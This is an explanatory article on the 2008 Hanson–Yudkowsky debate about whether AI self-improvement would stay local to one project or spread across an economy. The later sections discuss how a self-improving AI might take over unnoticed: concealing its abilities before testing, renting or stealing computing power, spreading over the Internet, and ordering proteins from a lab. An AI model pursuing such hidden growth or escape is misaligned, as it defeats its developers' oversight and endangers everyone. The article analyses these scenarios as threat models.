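# Local versus economy-wide self-improvement in the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008

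## The 2008 debate and what it asked

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, also known as the AI-foom debate, was an exchange of blog posts in 2008 about how machine intelligence would grow once machines could help improve it. Robin Hanson, an economist, expected the gains to build up across a whole economy of firms, programs and people that trade with and copy one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI), thought a single system would probably come to make most of its gains itself, fast enough to get far ahead of everyone else. The disagreement bears on secrecy because a machine that improves without outside help might also improve without outsiders knowing.

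### How the debate ran

Both men wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University in Virginia, and had earlier trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the safety of very capable AI. In their first exchange, on 23 June 2008, Yudkowsky sketched the history of life and thought as a search for good designs, and Hanson replied. The main series began on 12 November with a post by Hanson and ran into December. Carl Shulman, who wrote on the risks of advanced AI, contributed two guest posts on computer copies of human brains, and the economist James Miller contributed one, "Billion Dollar Bots".

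*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and their authors' comments on them. It also includes a summary by Kaj Sotala, a technical report by Yudkowsky, and the transcript of a live rematch. According to LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's posts, the rematch took place in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Haggstrom (2013), a Swedish mathematician who reviewed the book, found both men open to the possibility that they were wrong.

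Yudkowsky built up his view one premise at a time in long posts, while Hanson kept asking for the main argument and at one point proposed a pause until Yudkowsky was ready to give it. Each man also described the other's position, and some of the clearest statements of either view come from the opponent, though Yudkowsky warned that his version of Hanson's view might be a straw man.

### Where the two men parted

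On 18 November Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost without precedent, and that some people should already be working on how to make it "friendly". They disagreed most about the chance that one hand-written AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from almost no power to overwhelming power. Hanson put this below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Since the second figure is a guess and covers a wide range, the two figures show the direction of the disagreement better than its size.

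Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design would at some point gain ability very quickly, and that most of the gain would stay inside that one system. Hanson argued that useful improvements are numerous, mostly small, and come from many contributors, and that they leak or are sold, so a leading project would stay within reach of the others.

Based on earlier jumps in growth, such as those brought by farming and industry, Hanson thought the next one might cut the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. Yudkowsky therefore said that Hanson objected to the word "local" in his scenario, whereas most others who rejected it objected to the word "fast".

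Hanson opened the November series by imagining a company, UberTool, that owns tools for making better tools. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, planning to improve in private until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers to imagine they were venture capitalists and say what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary firm with ordinary tools would not be enough, and that the invention would have to rank with the appearance of animal brains or human brains. The debate over the following weeks was largely about whether a self-improving AI is an UberTool or something different.

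### The terms of the argument

FOOM is Yudkowsky's word for a very fast rise in a machine's intelligence, driven by the machine improving itself. On 1 December he described it as taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and producing a system far more intelligent than anything else around, able to quickly develop technology that would take humans decades. Ten days later he wrote that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years.

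In local self-improvement, most of the improvements a system uses come from inside that system or its project, whereas in economy-wide self-improvement most come from others through trade, copying or leaks. The distinction does not depend on speed. Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's view described a collective FOOM in which many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, no single AI can do everything, and the whole population improves at a compounding rate, like a modern economy but with a shorter doubling time.

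Locality is a matter of degree, since every project buys something from outside, even if only chips and electricity. The in-house share measures locality as the fraction of the progress a project uses that the project makes itself. Yudkowsky had this quantity in mind when he considered, for the sake of argument, a world in which an AI's improvements to itself do not dominate its total rate of progress.

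A project can have a high in-house share without any machine improving itself, because people may be doing all the work. Measuring self-improvement therefore also requires the automated share, which is the fraction of a project's own research work that its AI systems do. If progress were proportional to research work, the AI systems in a project with an in-house share of 0.8 and an automated share of 0.25 would account for 0.8 × 0.25, or a fifth, of the progress the project uses. FOOM as Yudkowsky described it requires both shares to be high.

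The letter k stands for the average number of further improvements that one improvement leads to. Yudkowsky took it from nuclear physics. In the pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942, k was the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that went on to split another. The reaction fades if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In Fermi's first self-sustaining run, k was only 1.0006, and the intensity doubled every two minutes.

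The same sum applies to improvements. If each one leads on average to k more, a single starting improvement yields 1 + k + k² + k³ + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. The total is two improvements when k is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9, and a hundred when it is 0.99. When k is 1 or above, there is no finite total. A small change in a system's design can therefore make an enormous difference when k is near 1, but very little when k is far from it.

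Yudkowsky called the comparison inexact because neutrons are interchangeable, while a program cannot repeatedly apply the same improvement to the same line of code and has to find a new one each time. He also said that economists seldom try to count how many discoveries it takes to produce the next.

The value of k also depends on how large a system one measures. Suppose that an improvement made in one laboratory leads on average to 1.2 others across the industry, only 0.3 of them in the same laboratory. The industry's growth then sustains itself, but an isolated laboratory would get about 1.4 improvements in total for each one it started with and then stall. Hanson could accept a k above 1 for the whole economy, but Yudkowsky's scenario requires k to be above 1 within a single system.

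Near the end of the series, Hanson introduced the other main pair of terms, architecture and content. A system's architecture is its most important and least modular features, and its content is the many small modular features that it accumulates. In a chess program, the method of searching through moves would be architecture, and a stored library of openings would be content. Yudkowsky's model example of architecture was the Bayes net, a way of representing which events make which others more or less probable. Content, in Hanson's sense, includes both facts, such as the name of a capital city, and habits of attention, such as which patterns to expect in what one sees. The distinction matters for locality because a small group can discover a powerful architecture, but large amounts of content usually take many contributors.

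An em, which Hanson first called a "bot", is a working computer emulation of a particular human brain. Hanson thought ems would probably come before hand-written AI, and guessed they would arrive within two to six decades. An em could run faster than a living person, and its owner could copy it like any other program, so an economy could grow very quickly on ems alone before anyone understood how to design a mind.

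In his second post, Shulman questioned how peaceful such an economy would be. He argued that human owners could keep their wealth only if ems submitted to being switched off whenever cheaper ones came along, and that anyone with that much control over ems could also use them to take over the world.

### Artificial intelligence in 2008

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, AI projects had little to trade with one another. Yudkowsky wrote that December that a programmer starting a new AI system could get standard datasets, such as databases of recorded chess games, but could not buy knowledge that another program had already produced and plug it in. Only a few algorithms were in general use. The designs he saw at conferences on general-purpose AI differed so much that he could hardly imagine how any two of them would exchange what they had learned.

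The best-known attempt to build a shared store of knowledge was Cyc, a project led by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Its staff entered commonsense knowledge by hand. Hanson admired it, but Yudkowsky thought it contained almost no real knowledge.

Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on the facts about incompatible designs but disagreed about whether the incompatibility would last. Yudkowsky took it as a reason to expect improvements to stay where they arose, while Hanson saw it as the usual disorder of a young technology, which competition would reduce to a few common standards.

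Their discussion dealt mainly with two routes to machine intelligence: programs written by hand and emulations of human brains, or ems. Today's leading systems are based on large neural networks that learn from great quantities of text, which fit neither route. Yudkowsky recalled that when an acquaintance asked whether he was using neural networks, he replied, "I think emphatically not." This difference makes it harder to judge the debate by later events, because a prediction about hand-written programs can fail for reasons that have little to do with whether self-improvement is local.

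### Hidden from whom

Self-improvement can be hidden from the world, so that at most the project running the system knows of it, much as a firm keeps a trade secret. Commenting on one of Hanson's posts, Shulman observed that firms quite commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and mentioned Google and the investment firm Renaissance. The people responsible in such a firm know what they have and keep it from their competitors.

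It can also be hidden from the people who build and run the system, as fraud can be hidden from a company's managers. For example, a bookkeeper pays invoices from a supplier that does not exist, and the managers, who have every right to inspect the books, sign the accounts each month. A bank clerk may still become suspicious before the managers do. Similarly, an outsider affected by an AI system's behaviour could notice something that its developers had overlooked.

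The two conditions can easily occur together in internal deployment, when a developer uses a model for its own work before or without releasing it publicly. During that time, outsiders have no access to the model. Whether the developers know what it is doing depends on what they record and how closely they read those records.

Where improvement comes from matters here because outsiders who deal with a project learn something about what it can do. A project that buys or borrows improvements has suppliers and partners, and probably customers who pay for the next round of work, while a system that needs little from others gives them fewer chances to notice it. Hanson described Yudkowsky as fearing that an AI that grows largely by internal means might never be both visible to others and still weak enough to stop.

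That link is plausible but needs testing, because a project that makes all its own discoveries can still draw attention through its chip orders and power use, and one that buys openly from others can keep secret what it does with the purchases.

The in-house share is the wrong measure for the developers, because they are inside the project and its private discoveries may well be their own. The automated share is a better guide to what matters for them, which is how much the system still depends on them. As it rises, the developers do less of the research themselves and have fewer chances to notice unexpected changes. However, they control the computers the system runs on, so they can inspect it in a way no outsider can.

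## Hanson's case: improvement shared across an economy

Hanson had objected to the idea of self-sufficient growth long before he debated Yudkowsky. He wrote in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), whose title uses the economist's word for doing without trade, that people who expect great technological change tend to imagine future machines and communities needing far less from the rest of the world than they probably will. Hanson expected great change himself, so he was correcting his own side. He revised the essay in 2001 and posted extracts from it during the debate.

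Hanson argued that until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that made almost everything they used. Today a shop's goods usually come from far away and are made with parts and materials from other distant places. The world gains much more from letting each place specialise than it spends on this transport, even though the transport seems extravagant. Hanson suggested that people underrate this dependence because human minds evolved in self-sufficient tribes. His economic argument does not depend on that explanation, which is speculative.

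One of his examples was Eric Drexler's proposal for refrigerator-sized factories that could build almost any consumer product atom by atom. Manufacturing took about 15% of economic output when Hanson wrote, and the machinery for it took about 5%. Precise control of atoms could directly lower only the cost of the machinery. Even if the machinery became free, the saving would be about 5% of output. Saving the rest of the cost of manufacturing would require machines that could also handle quality control, waste and errors without human help.

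In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson wrote that a tractor can have thousands of parts, each relying on dozens of technologies. Even a spectacular gain in one part usually improves the whole only a little, he argued, and further gains of the same size in that part help less and less. He thought the same was true of organisations and whole industries, so a project with one brilliant advance still needs ordinary advances from many other people.

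### The local singularity

*Dreams of Autarky* describes the scenario that Hanson and Yudkowsky later debated. In this scenario, which Hanson called a local singularity, a small country or large corporation makes a sudden advance that also makes further advances easier, and it repeats the process until it can take over nearly everything. In one version, a computer program learns to improve itself at an ever-increasing rate. Hanson specified that the growth had to happen quickly and "at-first-quietly" enough that nobody could stop it in time.

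Hanson said that every version assumes a technology that is very powerful and autonomous. Progress in the field must depend only on advances within it, a small group must be able to keep producing those advances at will, and the advances alone must be enough for the group to take over the world. In other words, the group's in-house share must stay close to 1 throughout its rise. He wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology.

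Hanson pointed instead to economies that grow together. Smaller chips keep getting harder to design, for example, but a richer world can spend more on designing them. When distance cut regions off from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly. He accepted that self-sufficiency was physically possible, but doubted that people would choose it, because small groups that trade remain far more capable than those that do not.

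Yudkowsky replied that automation favours closed systems. Automating one step in a factory brings only a small gain while people still do the other steps, because they slow the whole line. Removing the last people brings a much larger gain. Hanson answered that extensive automation need not lead to local production, since different groups could each automate one part of the work and exchange results. The automated share differs from the in-house share, because a project could leave all its research to machines and still get most of its improvements from outside.

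Yudkowsky then offered the ordinary computer as a counterexample. Sending information costs almost nothing, yet a typical computer does its hard calculations on its own chips instead of passing them to distant specialised processors. He admitted that the example proved nothing by itself. It is also weaker now, because people who use AI systems mostly send their requests to distant data centres full of specialised chips.

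### Tools that improve tools

Hanson's imaginary firm UberTool, which improves its tools in private, is an extreme version of a common process in which people use one type of tool to improve another. Sometimes these improvements form a loop. Better machine tools make better measuring instruments, for example, which in turn help make better machine tools. When such loops are short and each tool greatly improves the next, the whole set improves quickly, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. He thought that these storms usually ended quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

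Such a storm lasts only while k is above 1, so UberTool's investors would be betting that k could stay above 1 inside a single firm long enough for that firm to overtake everyone else.

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer best known for inventing the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that his team build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 he demonstrated a system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He understood long before most people how computer tools could be used to improve one another, and his skilled team worked on the idea for years. Hanson asked what odds an observer should have given that team of taking over the world.

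Engelbart himself never suggested that it might. His team's tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have changed much. He wrote that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

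Engelbart's team lost its funding, and nobody can know what it would have done with another decade of money, so its story is weaker evidence than it first appears. It helps Hanson more that the team did not speed up dramatically while it was funded and using its own tools. Yudkowsky accepted the history but thought the team lacked what he called recursivity, by which he meant how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

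### What lets one competitor pull ahead

On 16 November, after discussing particular examples, Hanson asked a general question: when several firms compete to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, what determines how far the best product will be ahead of the others? Of the fifteen factors in the list that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, six widen the gap, five narrow it or help the losers survive, and four can work either way.

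| Effect | Factor | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Widens the gap | Unequal resources | Competitors with different resources perform differently. |
| Widens the gap | Cumulative advantage | Earlier wins make the next win easier. |
| Widens the gap | Grabbing it first | The first to arrive can seize something worth far more than it costs to take and defend. |
| Widens the gap | Competitor effort | Results vary more when competitors work longer or spend more before anyone compares them. |
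| Widens the gap | Lumpy design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. |
| Widens the gap | Legal barriers | Laws may stop competitors from sharing standards, information or inputs. |
| Narrows the gap | Interdependence | A winner's gains also go to the firms that supply it. |
| Narrows the gap | Information leaks | Competitors copy the best product. |
| Narrows the gap | Shared standards | Competitors can understand and use what leaks. |
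| Narrows the gap | Antitrust | Society may prevent a few firms from winning too much. |
| Helps losers survive | Many niches | Each competitor can adapt to a different part of the market. |
| Either way | Number of competitors | With more of them, the best beats the second best by less but the average by more. |
| Either way | Sharing deals | Firms that own parts of each other share more information, but they also mind less if another wins. |
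| Either way | Sensitivity to quality | Demand may depend heavily on quality or hardly at all. |
| Either way | Network effects | Users may want the product that others use, whatever its quality. |

Yudkowsky agreed with all the factors on the list and proposed others, including recursivity and differences in design. He thought differences in design make competitors' results vary more and may undo the benefit of shared standards. He also thought that competitors share more readily when they have similar values. Engelbart was therefore more likely to share the mouse with fellow scientists than rival AI projects were to cooperate. Hanson added many of the suggestions to his list, but he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

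Hanson's case relies mainly on leaks, shared standards and mutual dependence, which reinforce one another. A rival can adopt a leaked design almost at once if it uses the same standards, but the design is of little use if the rival's system works on different principles. Mutual dependence spreads the gains even without a leak. If a leading project buys chips from one firm and data from another, its success makes both suppliers richer, and they can sell to its competitors as well.

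Hanson thought history showed these forces getting stronger. In his June 2008 Overcoming Bias post *Outside View of Singularity*, he listed four past jumps to faster growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. The groups that started each jump gained an advantage, but the advantage seemed to shrink each time, and he gave three possible reasons for this.

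One reason was that fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy, so leaders have fewer generations in which to outbreed everyone else. *Dreams of Autarky* says the economy doubled about every 200,000 years before farming, every thousand years before industry, and every fifteen years recently. With 25 years to a generation, that is 8,000 generations per doubling, then 40, then less than one. Hanson noted that this reason is sensitive to generation length. It therefore provides little reassurance about software, which can copy itself in minutes.

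He put more trust in the other two reasons. As people get better at sharing information, a new insight can spread without its discoverers having to displace anyone. Competitors that depend on each other also find it harder to displace each other. Hanson said that Britain, which started the Industrial Revolution, did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, to which it was closely tied, while Western Europe as a whole gained substantially on outsiders. A chimpanzee cannot copy a human invention the way one farmer can copy another, and Hanson thought this kind of barrier to passing on innovations was the main reason for the enormous leads of humans over other animals and of life over non-life.

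The pattern rests on only four events, and during the debate Hanson put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. One of his readers wrote in a comment on Overcoming Bias that AI differs from the earlier cases because farming and industrial methods are easy to reverse engineer, while it is extremely difficult for outsiders to work out how an AI works if the firm keeps its code on its own server.

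Hanson's argument about generations also depends on rivals catching up within a fixed fraction of the economy's doubling time. If they are always half a doubling time behind, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as they are, however fast the economy grows. But if secrets last for a fixed time, the leader's advantage increases as the doubling time shrinks. A three-month lead makes the leader about 1% more capable when the economy doubles every fifteen years, eight times as capable when it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times as capable when it doubles every week. Since Hanson expected the next doubling time to be between a week and a month, his argument requires secrets to leak faster as the economy speeds up. They might, because the people or machines copying them would also be faster, but we cannot tell from the history of farming and industry.

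The amount of sharing also depends on what competitors expect of each other. Hanson warned that a group that saw a new technology as a total war would refuse to share it, and that others might then have to do the same. He hoped that firms would seek ordinary profits and allow themselves to depend on one another. Yudkowsky thought that expectations would decide the outcome only for moderately powerful technologies such as nanotechnology, where sharing keeps competitors roughly level and secrecy lets one of them build up its lead. With AI, he expected a more sudden jump, in which one further discovery could give its owner the option of taking over the world even if competitors had traded everything until then. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky needed a very good additional argument that AI would be so much more winner-take-all than any earlier technology.

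### Shared designs and shared knowledge

Hanson answered Yudkowsky's point about incompatible designs in a 6 December post, "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that almost every new technology first appears in many different forms and then settles into the one that later seems obvious. Early cars, for example, included steam-powered ones, and some cities sent mail through pneumatic tubes. As people learn what works, a few popular designs become locked in because people benefit from using what others use, and competitors turn to smaller variations on those designs. Those who keep to unusual standards usually end up marginal.

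Hanson thought AI looked different from other software in 2008 because the people Yudkowsky had met at conferences were visionaries and academics, who had little reason to make their systems compatible. Firms selling software try much harder to match standards and share code. Hanson expected AI developers to do the same once they had real customers, and today's leading systems do share one broad design.

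Convergence matters to Hanson's case because it lets content accumulate. He imagined a large community of developers who follow common standards, share content and compete for customers. Their systems improve mainly by gaining more and better content, at a rate that depends mostly on how much they already have and little on architecture. The whole AI sector might then grow very quickly and, as Yudkowsky pointed out, might leave humans behind, but no project would get far ahead of the others. A project working alone from scratch would have to rebuild what the community already shared.

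Hanson went further and called it "pure fantasy" that one could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby was an example of exactly that. Hanson answered that a baby inherits a lot of information about which patterns to expect and attend to, and that its parents then direct its attention and tell it many things. Yudkowsky said he pictured an AI in much the same way, except that it would start with substantially less built in and learn more. Hanson still thought that any successful AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity had accumulated. But an AI would not need a shared library of ready-made AI knowledge to inherit this. If a single project could extract it from public text, Hanson could be right that content is important but wrong that it would keep the projects level.

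Cyc, Douglas Lenat's store of commonsense knowledge, was Hanson's main example of how such sharing might begin. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that modified some of its own rules. Hanson reported that Lenat concluded from it that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat planned to enter knowledge into Cyc by hand until the system knew enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. In 1993 he and his colleague R. V. Guha described Cyc as a shared resource that many programs could draw on. Hanson thought that if knowledge was anywhere near as important as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats.

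Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English name in a system with a random string of characters to see what the system could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with little more than some simple mathematics. Hanson objected that a person whose every word became a random string could no longer hold a conversation either. He did not think Cyc was close to success. It seemed to hold only a small fraction of human common sense, and he said it gave little cause for optimism about human-level AI anytime soon. He used it as an example of researchers pooling knowledge instead of starting over with each new project.

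### An economy of ems

Hanson thought that ems, if they came first, might provide a different basis for shared improvement. An em would begin with everything its human original knew, without anyone having to type it in, and developers could later move some of that mental content into new architectures.

In Hanson's account of how an em industry might start, the leading project would first try to make its em cheaper to run. It would quickly find several orders of magnitude of savings, and then further savings would become hard to find. A few key insights would bring large gains, but most of the gain would come from many small improvements. Once the em cost substantially less than human workers in some profession, the project would start selling it, because the revenue would be irresistible even if selling risked more leaks. Different teams might be the first to make a faithful em, the first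 to sell one, and the first to get costs very low. Success would depend on suppliers, distributors and regulators as well as on discoveries.

Hanson expected unequal results. The leading firm might make trillions in profit, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain once had. But he thought leaks would limit these leads, so that nobody could take over the world without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

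Carl Shulman replied that ems would make a powerful cartel possible. A government could scan a few loyal experts, run millions of copies of them, test the copies' loyalty, and restore them from saved versions if their aims began to drift. Hanson doubted that the copies would cooperate so well. He argued that twins fight, ideologues split into factions, and a firm seeking profit would choose people for their skills and sanity instead of their loyalty. His answer works better against a private firm than against a state willing to select for obedience. Hanson accepted that a powerful dictator might run an em project in this way, and called it an ugly prospect to avoid.

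He also described how one group could gain a sudden lead. If scanning and brain modelling were ready well before computers became cheap enough to run ems, ems would replace human workers gradually as computer prices fell. But if one group alone made the last modelling breakthrough when the necessary computers already cost far less than human wages, it could gain enormous wealth to use as it liked. Hanson's expectation of a broad em economy therefore depends partly on the order in which the technologies arrive.

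### How much growth a takeover would need

On 7 December Hanson tried to quantify the alternative to his view by imagining a series of twenty deep insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and gives it just enough extra power to find the next. Twenty doublings would make the system about a million times as effective. Hanson wrote that this would still be nowhere near enough to take over the world, and that he had seen no evidence in AI research of such a dense series of insights.

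Three days later he estimated that an AI that grew from unimportance to world power within about a week would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten), "or sixty doublings". Sixty doublings are in fact only about eighteen orders of magnitude (2⁶⁰ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸), and twenty orders would take about 66 doublings, but the slip makes little difference to his argument. Sixty doublings in a week would mean one every 2.8 hours. Twenty insights of the kind he imagined would provide only twenty doublings, leaving forty more, a factor of about a trillion. For twenty insights to produce all sixty doublings, each would have to make the system eight times as effective.

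Hanson also doubted the reasoning behind predictions of such fast growth. Anyone can write equations in which growth accelerates to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else. In real economies, dozens of factors affect one another and some slow others down, so the usual result is steady exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. A FOOM would need a feedback loop much stronger than all the forces working against it.

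Yudkowsky rejected Hanson's figures for time and size. He did not expect an improvement of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He suggested that the AI would take some number of years to reach a critical point, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it reached nanotechnology, and by more after that. Two to six orders of magnitude are about seven to twenty doublings. The run of twenty insights that Hanson had called far too small would therefore be enough to take an AI from the critical point to nanotechnology, even at the top of Yudkowsky's range.

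Part of the difference comes from what each man was counting. Hanson said he meant an AI's total capacity to do things, something like its economic product. The world held ten billion people, to the nearest order of magnitude, so an AI able to take over would need about ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one person. The rest of his twenty orders would have to be the gap between the AI's starting capacity and one person's, for which he gave no separate figure. Yudkowsky was counting only the improvement needed to reach nanotechnology, which he expected to supply much of the remaining power. Under his assumptions, an AI could need far fewer insights than Hanson thought, but it would also need a way to turn better thinking into control of the physical world without relying on other people's factories.

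## What each view implies about hidden self-improvement

In a post on 7 December 2008, which he and Yudkowsky later reprinted, Hanson began to wrap up the debate and described what he thought Yudkowsky feared. In this scenario, a single AI grows within a few weeks "from weak and unnoticed" to strong enough to take over the world, and others never have a chance to notice it while they can still destroy it.

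The word "unnoticed" was Hanson's, and the idea recurs in his other summaries of Yudkowsky's view. A day earlier he had written of an AI that starts out so small that no one notices it. In 2013 he wrote of a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement that might take over the world in a weekend. In his reply on 8 December, Yudkowsky addressed the phrase about weeks but not the word "unnoticed". He wrote that a week sounds short to a person, but that a processor of the day could carry out about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in that time.

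Hanson thought the scenario would be less worrying if manufacturing were less local, surveillance of technology were stronger, and intelligence were "multidimensional". He did not explain why, but each condition would make others more likely to notice an AI while it is still weak.

An AI that depends on other people's factories has to place orders, and a supplier may become curious about an unusual customer but may learn very little from the order. At the Jane Street debate in 2011, Yudkowsky described an AI that works out how proteins fold and emails a DNA sequence to a commercial laboratory, which sends back the proteins within 72 hours. The laboratory would have a record of the sale but would learn almost nothing about the buyer unless it could tell what the proteins were for.

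Surveillance would help outsiders even if the project told them nothing. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson had argued that people who try to keep separate identities online would often fail, because a small leak can let others link those identities. An AI that rented computers under several names would run the same risk.

If intelligence consists of many separate abilities, an AI will probably gain them unevenly, becoming impressive at some tasks while still poor at others. At Jane Street, Hanson compared intelligence to the quality of a great city, which lies in thousands of details, while Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a single machine with a function. But Yudkowsky also expected the first working AI to be immensely faster than a person at arithmetic and perhaps slower at scientific research. His view therefore also includes a stage of visibly uneven ability, though perhaps only the AI's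 developers would see it.

### A secret that the project keeps

When Yudkowsky remarked that a FOOM might take two years, Hanson commented that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that they were still discussing a local FOOM, and that maintaining security for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of".

Yudkowsky's reply is about a project hiding from the outside world. People maintain security because they know they have something to protect. A project could guard its computers against outsiders and still misjudge what was running on them, but that would be a separate failure, and his reply gives no reason to expect it.

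Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed secrecy again at Jane Street, in an exchange transcribed in their book. Yudkowsky said that organisations can keep secrets if they are willing to spend a bit more money. When Hanson asked why firms do not keep more of them, Yudkowsky answered that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, does so successfully. The example shows that a body with exceptional resources and legal powers can keep secrets for a long time, but it is weaker evidence of how often an ordinary project could. Kept secrets are also hard to count, because outsiders usually learn of a secret only when it gets out.

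Hanson's explanation was that secretive projects learn less from others. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that employees will take its secrets with them when they leave, because it gains from what leaks out of other companies. Firms accept a similar tradeoff when they send staff to conferences. A project that cuts itself off loses much of this information and has to make more of its own discoveries. Hiding can therefore make a project local, as well as the reverse.

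Secrecy is less of a disadvantage for a project that can use other people's research without sharing its own, and published research is open to anyone. When an audience member suggested that researchers have good reasons to release partial results, Yudkowsky said, to laughter, that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs.

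Hanson's year of warning also depends on how the growth is spread over the two years. Suppose a FOOM consists of twenty doublings in capability. Outsiders notice the system after three doublings, when it is eight times as capable as at the start, and can no longer stop it after ten, when it is about a thousand times as capable. If the doublings are evenly spaced, outsiders have just over eight months to act. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, they have about three months. Hanson expected something like the first pattern and Yudkowsky something like the second. Under Yudkowsky's assumption, outsiders would get a year of warning only if they noticed the system when it had doubled just once.

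### What the developers would have to miss

Growth that is also hidden from the developers requires more assumptions. The developers must be unable to read what the system has changed and must fail to account for the computing it uses. If the growth lasts long enough for them to test the system, the system must also have a reason to conceal its abilities.

Yudkowsky's post of 3 December describes three ways an AI might develop, which differ in how much the developers would see. In the one he called the major nightmare, programmers with little or no deep understanding of intelligence build a mind less intelligent than they are that does low-quality work much faster. Its k, the average number of further improvements each improvement triggers, rises above 1, and it climbs to the level of a very smart human. It then comes to understand intelligence, which begins the fastest part of the FOOM.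 Programmers who did not fully understand the original system would struggle to follow its later versions.

In another version, which Yudkowsky thought less likely, the AI performs many tasks well but cannot usefully modify itself. Its researchers make the improvements, perhaps until it reaches average human ability, so they would be unlikely to miss its progress. Yudkowsky hoped instead for programmers who understand intelligence well enough to prove that each change is safe. Their AI would not make any improvement they had not yet verified, so it could not become more capable without their knowledge unless the proofs were wrong.

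Yudkowsky wrote of an AI that might modify itself a billion times in succession. Even a good programmer who reviewed one change a minute, day and night, would need about 1,900 years to read them all. Developers would have to rely on samples, summaries and tests, and might use other programs to read the changes.

Developers who cannot read a program can still notice its growth by measuring what it does, for instance by giving it a problem that it failed to solve a month earlier. Someone at Jane Street asked whether the decisive moment would come when people could no longer understand the software they had made. "We're there," Hanson said, laughing. The questioner pointed out that programmers can still take such software apart piece by piece. Yudkowsky said that incomprehensible software was not a key part of how he imagined events, and that, other things being equal, it is bad not to understand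 one's own program. His case for local growth rests mainly on a machine's ability to redesign itself and the difficulty of sharing the results, and it does not require that developers fail to understand their software.

An AI's computing is harder to hide if it needs more than its developers gave it. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might find a service with almost unlimited demand, rent huge amounts of computing power, and use only half of it to pay the bills. He also suggested that it might spread over the Internet, and at Jane Street he added that it could buy or steal capacity from large computing clusters. Even if its developers missed this expansion, outsiders could notice the bills and contracts for rented computing, or the slowdown of machines whose capacity had been stolen.

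But Yudkowsky also thought that self-improvement could bring an AI close to the limits of its existing hardware, and the accounts might then show nothing odd. For example, a laboratory might give an AI a thousand processors for chemistry, and the AI might use fifty of them to improve its own code. If the new code is 10% faster, the remaining 950 processors do as much chemistry as 1,045 did before. The staff would see slightly better results from the same machines.

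Yudkowsky mostly had in mind a team that is trying to build an AI that can reprogram itself, and such a team would plan for it to use computing power on self-improvement. The team would know that the system was improving and could be wrong only about how much it had improved. That is a smaller mistake than not noticing self-improvement at all, and it is easier to imagine careful people making it.

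In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant objected that an AI becomes superintelligent only after it has outgrown all the others, so its superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. Another replied that no superintelligence is necessary, because developers do not know what their models can do before or during training, or even for a while afterwards. This explains how developers could overlook a single jump in ability, but it explains less well how they could miss a long series of improvements, which would give them repeated chances to notice. To keep such a series hidden, the system would have to learn to conceal its abilities before anyone measured them properly.

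### Speed and warning

Yudkowsky argued on 3 December that nobody can count on warning or on time to react. He gave the example of a plutonium sphere that accidentally becomes "prompt critical", meaning that the neutrons its atoms release immediately are enough to keep the reaction growing. Its neutron output can double in a tenth of a second even when k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is only 1.0006.

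Fermi's pile had the same k as the plutonium, but its reaction took two minutes to double. At that k, doubling takes about 1,156 generations of neutrons in any material, so the average generation in the pile lasted about a tenth of a second. It lasted that long because some neutrons came out only after a delay. In the plutonium, the average generation would last less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The amount of warning therefore depends on the length of a generation as well as on k.

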